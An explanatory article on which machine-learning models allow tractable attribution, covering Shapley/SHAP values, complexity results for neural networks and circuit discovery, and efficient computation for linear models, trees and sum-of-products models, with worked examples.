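# Which models allow tractable attribution: linear models, shallow trees and attributions that factorise

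## What is an attribution, and what makes it tractable?

In machine learning, an attribution is a set of scores that divides a model's output among its input features or its training examples. Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a low score. An attribution over features has one number for income, one for payment history and so on. In the most common kind, these numbers add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. An attribution over training examples divides the same output among the past customers whose records the bank used to train the model.

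*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), describes the Shapley value as the most extensively studied attribution method. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. Applied to a model, it involves a sum over every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. The sum simplifies to a few terms for some models, but for others every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. An attribution is tractable when an algorithm can compute it in time polynomial in the size of the model and the input. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved that, when the features are independent, Shapley values are tractable for linear regression and decision trees but computationally hard for neural networks with sigmoid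 units and even for logistic regression.

### The Shapley value of a feature

A model with two yes-or-no features, F(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, approves a loan (output 1) only if the applicant has a steady income (x₁ = 1) and a clean payment record (x₂ = 1). Half of all applicants have a steady income, half have a clean record, and the two are independent. Before either feature is known, the average output is 1/4. Learning that x₁ = 1 raises the average to 1/2, and then learning that x₂ = 1 raises it to 1. In that order, income contributes 1/4 and the record contributes 1/2. In the opposite order, the contributions swap. Each feature's average contribution over both orders is 3/8.

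The general definition follows the same steps. A coalition S is a set of features with known values, and the value function v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the coalition. The first is a weight, and it comes from counting: of the d! orders in which the features can arrive, exactly |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! put the members of S before i and everything else after it. So the formula is the average contribution of feature i over all orders of arrival. With coalitions of known features, researchers call the result a SHAP value, after a framework that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017.

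Shapley justified this formula with a uniqueness proof. He required the scores to add up to the total, be equal for interchangeable players, be zero for a player who never adds anything, and behave linearly when two games are combined. Only this formula meets all four requirements for every game. The proof establishes how to divide v among the features, but not which v to use.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

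A model with five inputs cannot run on three, so v needs a rule for filling in the rest. The interventional value function draws the unknown features from their own joint distribution and ignores the known ones:

v(S) = E[ F(x_S, X_rest) ].

The conditional value function draws them from the distribution that they have among inputs that match x on S:

v(S) = E[ F(X) | X_S = x_S ].

If all features are independent, knowing some of them gives no information about the others, so the two rules give the same result for every model. Such a data distribution is fully factorised, meaning that the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its individual feature values. When features are correlated, the two rules can give different results.

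*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference between the conditional and interventional rules with a model that ignores one of its inputs. Let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and suppose the data contain only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1), equally often. At (1,1), the conditional rule gives v(∅) = 1/2 and v({2}) = 1, because x₁ is always 1 when x₂ is 1. Feature 2 therefore contributes 1/2 when it is added first and nothing when it is added second, so its SHAP value is 1/4 even though the model ignores it. Under the interventional rule, v({2}) stays at 1/2, so feature 2 scores 0 and feature 1 scores 1/2.

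Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional rule is the right one. They argue that the values fed to a program cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the real-world quantities they represent, and that dropping an input means intervening on the program. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used interventional ones only as an approximation, so on this view later attempts to improve the approximation made the attributions worse.

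The interventional rule also has drawbacks. It runs the model on inputs that may never occur, such as (1,0) in the example. It also gives a feature no credit for the information it carries about another, which someone worried about indirect influence may want, for instance when a postcode stands in for ethnicity. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call the choice between the two rules a "catch-22" in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Because the rules define different quantities, anyone who says that SHAP values are easy or hard to compute has to specify the rule whenever the features are correlated.

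### Linearity and efficiency

Most proofs about how hard SHAP values are to compute use two properties that Van den Broeck and colleagues state. Both hold under either value function.

By linearity, if a model is a weighted sum G = λ₁F₁ + … + λₖFₖ, then a feature's SHAP value in G is the same weighted sum of its SHAP values in F₁ to Fₖ. This holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the Shapley formula only adds, subtracts and rescales values of v. So if a model breaks into simpler models in this way, we can compute SHAP values for each one separately and then combine them.

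Efficiency means that the SHAP values of all features sum to F(x) − E[F]. For any order in which features are added, the contributions telescope from v(∅) = E[F] to v(all features) = F(x), and averaging over orders leaves the total unchanged. Given all d scores, we can therefore recover E[F] by running the model once to get F(x) and subtracting the sum of the scores. So computing the full set of scores is never much easier than computing the average output.

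Three features are enough to show the whole calculation. Let F = x₁·x₂·x₃ with independent fair binary features, and take the input (1,1,1). The output is 1 only if every unknown feature also turns out to be 1, so v is 1/8 for the empty coalition, 1/4 for one known feature, 1/2 for two and 1 for all three. For any one feature the sum is:

| Size of S | Coalitions of that size | Weight of each | What the feature adds | Total |
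|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8 | 1/24 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 | 2/24 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 4/24 |

Each feature receives 7/24. The three scores sum to 7/8, which is F(x) − E[F] = 1 − 1/8, as efficiency requires.

### Why the sum explodes

Every feature is either in a coalition or out of it, so d features give 2^d coalitions. Three features give 8, twenty give 1,048,576, and a hundred give about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact enumeration at around twenty features. Each v(S) is also an average, which with binary features can include 2^(d−|S|) ways of filling in the features outside S.

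The hardness results for SHAP values discussed so far concern exact computation. Averaging a feature's contribution over M randomly sampled feature orders gives an unbiased estimate of its SHAP value, with variance proportional to 1/M.

In the three-feature product, v depended only on the size of the coalition, so four values were enough instead of eight. Products with unequal factors allow a similarly short computation, so a model whose attribution reduces to a few such products avoids the exponential sum.

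### Reasons instead of scores

Some explanations consist of a set of features without scores. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) study the two main types in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. A sufficient reason for a prediction F(x) is a set of features such that the prediction stays the same whenever those features keep their values in x, however the others change. A contrastive reason is a set of features that can be changed to alter the prediction while all the others keep their values in x. A set S is therefore a sufficient reason exactly when the features outside S do not form a contrastive reason.

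The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, but a useless one, so we look for sets that are small in one of two senses. A reason is smallest if no other reason has fewer features. It is subset-minimal if removing any of its features leaves a set that is no longer a reason. Bassan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that outputs 1 when x₁ = 1 or when x₂ and x₃ are both 1. At the input (1,1,1), feature 1 alone is a sufficient reason, and so is the pair of features 2 and 3. Both are subset-minimal, since neither x₂ nor x₃ suffices by itself, but only the single feature is smallest. Flipping the prediction at this input requires changing x₁ together with x₂ or x₃, so the smallest contrastive reasons have two features.

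A subset-minimal sufficient reason can be found in one pass, by starting with all the features and trying to discard each in turn, keeping each removal that leaves a sufficient reason. With d features this takes d tests of sufficiency, and whether each test is fast depends on the model. The order of removal determines which reason is found, so discarding x₁ first leads to the pair, while discarding x₂ first leads to the single feature. Finding the smallest sufficient reason has no such shortcut, and there can be a very large number of candidates. For example, if a model outputs the majority vote of 21 binary features and all of them are 1, every set of 11 features is a subset-minimal sufficient reason, and there are 352,716 such sets.

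An absolute guarantee often requires fixing nearly all the features, so many researchers relax it. A δ-sufficient reason is a set of features that, when fixed, keeps the prediction unchanged with probability at least δ if the remaining features are drawn from the data distribution. The one-pass method no longer works under this definition, because fixing one more feature can lower the probability. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when x₁ or x₂ is 1, and each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1,0), the output is 1 with probability 3/4 when no features are fixed, but fixing x₂ at 0 lowers this to 1/2.

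### What "hard" means

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those where a yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains those where a no answer has such a proof. For any model that runs in polynomial time, "Is S a contrastive reason?" is in NP, because the altered input proves a yes answer. "Is S a sufficient reason?" is in coNP, because a single input that agrees with x on S but gets a different prediction proves a no answer.

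Sigma-2-P, written Σ₂ᵖ, lies one level above both. It contains problems of deciding whether some short object passes every possible test. "Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features?" has this form because the object is a set of features, and it must guarantee the same prediction however the other features are filled in. Problems in #P (read "sharp P") involve counting solutions, while those in NP involve deciding whether one exists. Computing SHAP values involves #P because the average output of a yes-or-no model over fair independent features is the number of inputs with output 1, divided by 2^d.

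A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for everything in the class. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so the hardness results are conditional. However, a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard or #P-hard problem would show that P = NP, which few researchers expect.

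Parameterised complexity measures a problem by a parameter k, such as the depth of a tree, as well as by its total size n. A running time of 2^k·n stays manageable for shallow trees even as n grows, but a running time of n^k soon becomes unmanageable. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved in a running time where any factor that grows faster than a polynomial depends only on k.

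All of these are worst-case statements about a class of models. Attribution is hard for neural networks in the sense that no polynomial-time algorithm handles every network, unless P = NP. Many networks are still easy, such as one that copies its first input to the output. Hardness carries over to any class of models that contains the original one, and tractability to any class within it, but neither carries over from one explanation task to another. For decision trees with independent features, SHAP values take polynomial time to compute, but finding a smallest sufficient reason for a tree's prediction is NP-hard, a result from 2020 that Bassan and colleagues credit to Barceló and co-authors.

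### Computable, informative, stable, understood

A fast algorithm makes an attribution practical to compute, but it does not guarantee that the scores are informative, in the sense of narrowing down which function the model could be. In the three-feature example, each feature scored 7/24 at (1,1,1). The function G(x) = (7/12)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 3/4 has the same output at that input and the same average of 1/8, and it also treats its features alike, so efficiency and symmetry force the same three scores. But at (1,1,0) the product is 0 and G is 5/12. The scores at one input therefore do not distinguish a model that requires all three features from one that adds them up.

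Stability is a demand on pairs of models: if two models predict alike, their attributions should agree. The data with only (0,0) and (1,1) show how this can fail. A model that copies x₁ and a model that copies x₂ make the same predictions on every row, yet under the interventional rule each gives all the credit to a different feature. Under the conditional rule both models score 1/4 and 1/4. (In Sarpong and Commey's survey "stability" has another sense, that similar inputs to a single model get similar scores.)

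An attribution could meet all three demands and still not help a person understand the model. Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), argues that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas and that any claim about it should fix one definition. Under one definition he considers, a model is interpretable if a person could step through every calculation in reasonable time. By that standard, neither linear models nor decision trees are inherently interpretable, and a deep tree or a linear model with very many inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also warns against overinterpreting weights, because the coefficient that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or infancy.

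Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, defends the usual view that linear models are interpretable, but treats interpretability as a matter of degree. He takes understanding a model to mean grasping the function it computes. A linear function is easy to grasp because each weight gives the strength of one input, the inputs do not interact, and the same change in an input has the same effect everywhere. He grants that the function becomes harder to grasp as inputs are added, but notes that this is true of every kind of model. He sets aside the changing sign of a coefficient as a question of how the model relates to the world. His defence concerns what a person can do with the form of the function and hardly depends on computing time. A computer can produce the interventional SHAP values of a linear model with 10,000 features in a fraction of a second, but a person would still have to make sense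 of 10,000 numbers.

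## Why is exact attribution intractable for deep models?

A neural network can compute any logical formula, and the number of inputs that make the formula true can be calculated from the network's SHAP values. Counting those inputs is #P-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute exact SHAP values for every network unless P = NP.

### From a formula to a network

In a multilayer perceptron, the basic type of neural network, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, relu(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0.

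When the inputs are 0 or 1, ReLU neurons can compute logical operations. The neuron relu(1 − x) computes "not x". The neuron relu(x₁ + … + xₘ − (m − 1)) outputs 1 only if all m inputs are 1, so it computes "and". Combining these neurons gives "or", because "a or b" means the same as "not (not a and not b)". Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that replacing the operations one by one turns any formula into an equivalent network in polynomial time. Where a value has to skip a layer, an extra neuron passes it on unchanged.

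Take the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃). The first bracket is false only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, and the second only when x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0. Two hidden neurons detect these two cases:

u = relu(1 − x₁ − x₂)

w = relu(x₁ − x₃)

The output neuron F = relu(1 − u − w) is then 1 exactly when both brackets are true. A formula with a thousand such brackets needs a thousand hidden neurons. These all fit in one layer and every weight is 1, 0 or −1, so the encoding works even in a shallow network with simple weights.

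### From SHAP values to a count

If x₁ = 1, the formula is true when x₃ = 1, whatever x₂ is. If x₁ = 0, it is true when x₂ = 1, whatever x₃ is. So 4 of the 8 assignments satisfy the formula. When the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the network's average output equals this share, so E[F] = 4/8 = 1/2.

At the input (1,1,1) the output is 1, so by efficiency the three SHAP values sum to 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Individually they are 0, 1/8 and 3/8. (The 0 for x₁ is the result of cancellation: learning that x₁ = 1 lowers the average by 1/4 if only x₂ is known, and raises it by 1/4 if only x₃ is known.) Someone who has only these scores can run the calculation backwards, subtracting their sum from F(1,1,1) to get 1/2 and multiplying by 8 to get 4. For n features the same steps give

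number of satisfying assignments = 2ⁿ · [ F(x) − (φ₁ + … + φₙ) ].

Computer scientists call this counting problem #SAT. It is #P-complete, meaning it is both #P-hard and in #P. A fast exact algorithm for the SHAP values of all ReLU networks would therefore solve every problem in #P.

The proof uses independent, evenly distributed features, for which the interventional and conditional rules agree, so the problem is hard even without correlated data and under either rule. Even the single value v(∅) = E[F] is #P-hard to compute, so the number of coalitions is not the only source of difficulty. Van den Broeck and colleagues also proved the converse: with independent features, a fast method for computing averages gives a fast method for computing SHAP values. They prove hardness for sigmoid networks differently, using a single sigmoid neuron, which is a logistic regression model. They show that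 computing its average output is #P-hard even when all inputs are equally likely.

### Four questions about a prediction

Barceló and colleagues used the same encoding to study other kinds of explanation. They compared how hard it is to answer four queries about a prediction for three classes of models with yes-or-no features and outputs: multilayer perceptrons with ReLU neurons and a threshold at the output, single threshold neurons (perceptrons), and free binary decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees. Their motivating example is an imaginary journal that lets a model reject papers and must explain the rejections to the authors.

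| Query | Example for a rejected paper | Complexity for multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum change: can changing at most k features alter the prediction? | A better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough. | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason: do some k or fewer features settle the prediction? | Two features, length and font size, settled the matter. | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
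| Sufficiency check: does a given set of features settle the prediction? | Would any paper of this length and font size be rejected? | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions: with some features fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give output 1? | One in 20 papers that never cite the journal gets in. | #P-complete |

The proof that checking sufficiency is hard uses a network that encodes a formula, together with an input for which the network outputs 1. The empty set of features is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when the formula is true under every assignment, and deciding whether this holds is coNP-complete.

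To show that the minimum change is hard to compute, Barceló and colleagues use the problem of finding a graph's smallest vertex cover, where a vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every edge. They give each vertex a feature and write a formula that requires at least one endpoint of every edge to be 1. The formula is false when every feature is 0, and the fewest features that must change to 1 to make it true is the size of the smallest vertex cover, which is NP-hard to find.

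Counting completions is the problem closest to attribution, because dividing the count by the number of ways to fill in the unfixed features gives v(S) when features are independent and uniformly distributed.

The other two classes are easier. Only counting is hard for perceptrons, and only finding the minimum sufficient reason is hard for decision diagrams. Barceló and colleagues take this as formal support for the common belief that linear models and trees are more interpretable than neural networks. They add that complexity is only a stand-in for interpretability, which most definitions tie to human understanding. They also note that comparisons between classes depend on the choice of queries.

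### Are deeper networks harder to explain?

All of these hardness results for networks hold at a small, fixed number of layers. The classes NP, Σ₂ᵖ and #P therefore cannot distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, so Barceló and colleagues used parameterised complexity to look for a difference. Their parameter is k, the number of features that may change in the minimum-change query. Trying every set of k of the n features takes time of order nᵏ, and parameterised complexity examines how far an algorithm can improve on that when k is small.

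The W(Maj)-hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes used to measure the difficulty. Its standard problem is to decide whether a circuit of majority gates outputs 1 for some input with exactly k ones. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Level t allows at most t gates with many inputs on any path from input to output, and the circuit's depth must stay below some constant.

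Majority gates translate well into ReLU networks. If x of a gate's n inputs are 1, the gate's output is

relu(x − ⌊n/2⌋) − relu(x − ⌊n/2⌋ − 1),

where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. Two ReLU neurons therefore replace one gate, and the network needs no more layers than the circuit. By translating in both directions, Barceló and colleagues proved that for networks with 3t + 3 layers the minimum-change query is hard for level t and belongs to level 3t + 7.

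For t = 1, the result places the query for 6-layer networks in level 10. For t = 11, it makes the query for 36-layer networks hard for level 11. If level 11 contains harder problems than level 10, then 36-layer networks are harder to explain than 6-layer ones. The general version compares networks of 3t + 3 layers with networks of 9t + 27 layers.

This result covers only one of the four queries and does not cover SHAP values. It applies only to networks whose weights and biases have few digits, at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of neurons. It also assumes that every level of the hierarchy is strictly harder than the one below, which nobody has proved. Because it requires a large gap in depth, it does not show that adding one layer makes a network harder to explain.

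### Explanations from inside the network

The queries so far treat a network as a function of its inputs. Some researchers instead look inside the network for a circuit, a subset of neurons and the connections among them that accounts for some behaviour. These circuits are parts of a trained network, unlike the logical circuits above. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) found that most of the circuit explanations they studied for multilayer perceptrons are no easier to compute.

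In the table, a local query concerns particular known inputs and a global query concerns all possible inputs. The task in every query except robustness is to find a limited-size set of neurons. Each query remains intractable even when the quantities in the last column are kept small.

| Query | Local | Global | Still hard when these are small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit: gives the network's output with all other neurons removed | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | depth, inputs, outputs, weights, biases, circuit size |
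| Ablation: removing the neurons changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard | depth, inputs, outputs, weights, biases, set size |
| Clamping: holding the neurons at a given value changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard | depth, outputs, weights, biases, set size |
| Patching: giving the neurons their values from another input produces that input's output | NP-complete | NP-hard | depth, outputs, weights, biases, set size |
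| Necessary circuit: shares a neuron with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard | depth, inputs, outputs, weights, set size |
| Robustness: removing up to k neurons from a given set never changes the output | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | depth, inputs, outputs, weights, biases |

The technical term for the last column is W[1]-hard or harder. W[1]-hardness is the counterpart of NP-hardness for parameterised problems, and it rules out a fixed-parameter algorithm under a standard conjecture.

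A reduction from the clique problem shows that finding a small sufficient circuit is hard even in a shallow network. A clique is a set of graph vertices in which every pair shares an edge, and finding one with k vertices is W[1]-hard. The reduction builds a network with one input neuron, a neuron for each vertex, a neuron for each edge, and one output neuron. An edge neuron is active only if the neurons of both its endpoints are present. The output is 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons are active, which is the number of edges in a clique of size k. So a sufficient circuit with k vertex neurons, k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons, the input and the output exists exactly when the graph has such a clique. The network has four layers however large the graph is, and the size of the circuit depends only on k.

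Adolfi and colleagues also improved a result about input features by showing that finding a small sufficient reason is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. Greater depth may make some queries harder, as Barceló and colleagues found, but these queries are still not easy for shallow networks.

For most of these queries, they also ruled out efficient algorithms that find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within a factor arbitrarily near 1 of its size. They ruled out several kinds of randomised algorithm as well. All of these results assume standard conjectures.

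Some weaker queries are tractable. One is to find a sufficient circuit, which may contain any number of superfluous neurons, together with a single neuron whose removal breaks it. This is easy because if neurons are removed from the whole network one at a time, the output must change at some step. The circuit just before that step, together with the neuron removed at that step, is an answer. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a well-known automated method, which deletes components whose removal has little effect on behaviour, is suited to finding such circuits. That would explain why its results are often useful but neither minimal nor faithful on new inputs.

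The robustness query becomes fixed-parameter tractable when parameterised by the number of neurons under test. Checking whether a network can do without any of ten particular neurons is therefore feasible, even if the network is large.

### Does the worst case matter?

These theorems describe the worst case. Training may never produce a network that encodes a difficult formula or a hidden clique, and real networks may have regularities that an algorithm could exploit. Barceló and colleagues accept part of this objection and call for a finer analysis of which properties of a model determine how hard it is to interpret in practice.

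Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers know too little about trained networks to justify special assumptions. They also cite experimental evidence that different methods for finding circuits often disagree, and that some circuits match the network on test data but fail elsewhere. This evidence is weak because a fast method can fail on an easy problem if the method is poor or its criterion for a good circuit is vague.

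The results with fixed parameters answer the objection better. If trained networks are easy to explain, the reason cannot just be that they are shallow or have small weights, since networks with both properties can still be hard to explain. Adolfi and colleagues mention redundancy as another possible reason, because a search is more likely to find a circuit if many circuits produce the same behaviour. But those circuits would be competing explanations, and it is unclear which to believe.

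Experience with NP-complete problems supports the objection. Deciding whether a formula has any satisfying assignment (SAT) is NP-complete, yet SAT solvers work reasonably well on many instances that arise in practice. Adolfi and colleagues themselves suggest translating the local circuit queries into SAT problems so that researchers can use these solvers. Whether this would work for large trained networks is an empirical question that the theorems do not settle.

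### What remains possible

The counting argument rules out a fast exact algorithm for the whole class of ReLU networks, but even the hardest networks allow estimates with a small absolute error. Suppose the output lies between 0 and 1 and the features are independent. We can estimate a feature's score by averaging M sampled contributions, each computed with a random feature order and random values for the unknown features. Each contribution lies between −1 and 1, so the average has a standard error of at most 1/√M. With ten thousand samples, the standard error is at most 0.01, however many features there are. The hardness proof still holds because recovering the count for 100 features requires the sum of the scores to within about 4 × 10⁻³¹, and sampling would need more than 10⁶⁰ samples for that precision.

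A small relative error, however, is hard to guarantee. Barceló and colleagues show that no efficient randomised algorithm can count completions to within an arbitrarily small percentage for all networks unless NP = RP, where RP is a class of problems that randomised algorithms solve quickly. SHAP values are similarly hard to approximate. For any formula G, we can build the network for "G and y", where y is a new feature. At an input with y = 1, adding y to a coalition S raises the average output by half of G's average given S. The SHAP value of y is therefore positive if some assignment satisfies G, and 0 otherwise. So even telling a zero score from a positive one is NP-hard, and no polynomial-time algorithm can keep the relative error of every score below 100 per cent unless P = NP.

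Explaining a model's overall behaviour can be easier than explaining a single prediction. Bassan and colleagues define a global δ-sufficient reason as a set of features that, when fixed, leaves the prediction unchanged with probability at least δ on average over inputs. Fixing more features never lowers this average, though it can lower the probability for a single input. They prove that when a fixed dataset supplies the distribution, finding a subset-minimal global reason takes polynomial time for any model, including a neural network. The corresponding local task remains NP-hard for networks. Adolfi and colleagues found that global sufficient circuits are harder to find than local ones, because their global version requires agreement on every possible input instead of an average over a dataset.

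The theorems do not rule out tractable attribution for restricted classes of networks, provided that small networks in the class cannot encode arbitrary formulas. They also do not prevent exact analysis of a particular network. One with 15 binary features has only 32,768 possible inputs, so a computer can run the network on all of them and calculate every SHAP value exactly. For larger networks, researchers can sometimes prove facts about one explanation without solving the general problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work by Hadad and co-authors that uses verification software to certify that a given circuit stays faithful to its network under small changes to the input.

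## What does it mean for an attribution to factorise?

An attribution factorises when it reduces to a short sum of products in which each factor depends on only one feature. A computer can then find the SHAP values without listing the coalitions. The method uses the fact that if random quantities are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages.

### A single product

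Suppose a model multiplies d one-feature functions:

G(x) = g₁(x₁) · g₂(x₂) · … · g_d(x_d).

Let aᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) be the factor for feature i at the input we want to explain, and let mᵢ be the average of that factor over the data. If the features are independent, then

v(S) = (product of aᵢ over the features in S) · (product of mᵢ over the other features).

Each feature affects v(S) only through a choice between two numbers, aᵢ if its value is known and mᵢ if it is not. To add up v(S) over all coalitions of one size, we give each feature a bracket with both numbers and multiply the brackets:

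(m₁ + a₁z)(m₂ + a₂z) … (m_d + a_d z).

Here z is a placeholder whose exponent counts the known features. Expanding the product means picking one term from each bracket in every possible way. Picking aᵢz puts feature i in the coalition, and picking mᵢ leaves it out. Each coalition appears exactly once, so the coefficient of zᵏ is the sum of v(S) over all coalitions of size k.

For x₁·x₂·x₃ with fair binary features at the input (1,1,1), every mᵢ is 1/2 and every aᵢ is 1. The polynomial is

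(1/2 + z)³ = 1/8 + 3z/4 + 3z²/2 + z³.

The coefficients are the coalition values worked out earlier, added up by size. For example, 3/4 is the total for the three single features.

We can multiply the brackets together one at a time and collect equal powers of z after each step, so we never store more than d + 1 coefficients. The whole expansion takes about d² operations, which for 100 features is roughly 10,000 instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

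Adding feature j to a coalition replaces mⱼ with aⱼ and leaves every other factor alone. Its SHAP value is therefore

φⱼ = (aⱼ − mⱼ) · Σₖ [ k! · (d − 1 − k)! / d! ] · cₖ,

where cₖ is the coefficient of zᵏ in the product of all brackets except the one for feature j. In the example, that product is (1/2 + z)² = 1/4 + z + z². The weights for k = 0, 1 and 2 are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so the score is 1/2 · (1/12 + 1/6 + 1/3) = 7/24, the same as the sum over coalitions gave.

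Each feature needs its own polynomial, the product of every bracket except that feature's, and computing all d of them from scratch would take about d³ operations. One shortcut is to compute the full product once and divide out one bracket at a time. *ShaplEIG* (2026), a paper on estimating Shapley values, recommends storing the running products from the left and from the right instead, which is numerically more stable. The polynomial without feature j is then the product of the brackets before j times the product of those after it.

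Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, avoid even this last multiplication. They need only a weighted sum of the coefficients, so they build the weights into the right-hand products in advance. For each product, each score then takes about d further steps, and all d scores take about d². Their experiments used models that are sums of products, with the factor of an unknown feature set to 1 instead of its average. This leaves the form of the computation unchanged. Their method scaled to 1,000 features, while listing coalitions handled at most 20 features in 20 seconds.

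### Adding products together

SHAP values are linear in the model, so the SHAP values of a sum of products are the sums of the SHAP values of the individual products. Computing them for a model with M products therefore takes M times as much computation as for a model with one.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2020), in *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits*, use an invented classifier of conference papers as an example. It accepts a paper that follows the guidelines and has a deep theoretical result. Without such a result, the paper must follow the guidelines and offer both a new framework and nice applications. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the classifier is a sum of two products:

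F = guidelines · theory + guidelines · (1 − theory) · framework · applications.

Suppose the features are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. We want to explain why the classifier accepted a paper that has every feature except a deep theoretical result.

At this input, all four factors of the longer product are 1, and each has an average of 1/2. The product's output exceeds its average by 1 − 1/16 = 15/16, and by symmetry each feature receives a quarter of that, or 15/64. The shorter product has output 0 and average 1/4. Its formula assigns 1/2 · (1/4 + 0) = 1/8 to guidelines and −1/2 · (1/4 + 1/2) = −3/8 to theory.

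| Feature | Value | Score from the shorter product | Score from the longer product | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 1 | 8/64 | 15/64 | 23/64 |
| Theory | 0 | −24/64 | 15/64 | −9/64 |
| Framework | 1 | 0 | 15/64 | 15/64 |
| Applications | 1 | 0 | 15/64 | 15/64 |

The scores sum to 44/64 = 11/16. This equals F(x) − E[F] = 1 − 5/16, since the classifier accepts 5 of the 16 possible papers. The lack of a theoretical result has a negative score even though the classifier accepts the paper.

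### How many products does a model need?

This suggests comparing model classes by the number of products they need. The comparison below, which assumes independent features, combines separate results and is not a theorem from a single paper.

| Model | Number of products | Factors in each |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with d features | d, plus a constant | 1 |
| Factorisation machine (a linear model with added interactions between pairs of features) | about d²/2 | at most 2 |
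| Decision tree | one per leaf | at most the depth of the tree |
| Product-kernel machine (scores an input by its similarity to stored training points) | one per stored point | d |
| ReLU network | no efficient conversion to a short sum known | – |

Any function of d binary features is a sum of products if we allow enough of them. We can use a separate product for each of the 2^d inputs, or we can use parity functions. A parity function equals 1 if an even number of features in some set are 1, and −1 if an odd number are. It is a product because each feature in the set contributes a factor of 1 or −1. Every function of d binary features can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of the 2^d parity functions, as Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*. *SHAP values through General Fourier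 Representations* (2025) extends such expansions to independent features with more than two values and derives SHAP values from them.

Tractability therefore depends on whether a short sum exists and whether we can find it. The length of the sum can depend on which factors we allow. The product x₁·x₂·…·x_d is a single term, but its expansion in parity functions has 2^d terms, all with non-zero coefficients. The parity of all d features needs only one term in a parity expansion, but a decision tree that computes it needs 2^d leaves.

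If an efficient algorithm could convert every ReLU network into a short sum of products, we could use it to solve #SAT, the problem of counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula. We would convert a network that computes the formula, then find the average of each product by multiplying the averages of its factors. These averages add up to the network's average output, which gives the number of satisfying assignments. So no polynomial-time conversion works for all networks unless P = NP.

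For some networks, a short sum does not exist at all. Consider d binary features arranged in pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and a model that outputs 1 if the two features in every pair match. A ReLU network with a single hidden layer of d neurons can compute it:

F = relu( 1 − Σᵢ [ relu(xᵢ − yᵢ) + relu(yᵢ − xᵢ) ] ).

To see how many products the network needs, we can write its outputs in a square grid, with a row for every setting of the x features and a column for every setting of the y features. The grid has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so it is an identity matrix of rank 2^(d/2). The grid of a single product has rank at most 1, because each entry is a number for the row multiplied by a number for the column. A sum of M products therefore has rank at most M, so the network needs at least 2^(d/2) products, which is more than a billion for 60 features.

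Even so, the SHAP values of this network are easy to compute. The pairs are independent of one another, so the network's average output is the product of each pair's probability of matching. A short sum of products is sufficient for tractability but not necessary.

### Why computing averages is enough

When features are independent, SHAP values are tractable exactly when the model's average output is easy to compute. Anyone who has all the SHAP values can recover the average because, by efficiency, they sum to the model's output minus its average. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved the converse for every model that runs in polynomial time. If an algorithm can compute the model's average output under any fully factorised distribution, we can obtain the SHAP values by calling it a modest number of times.

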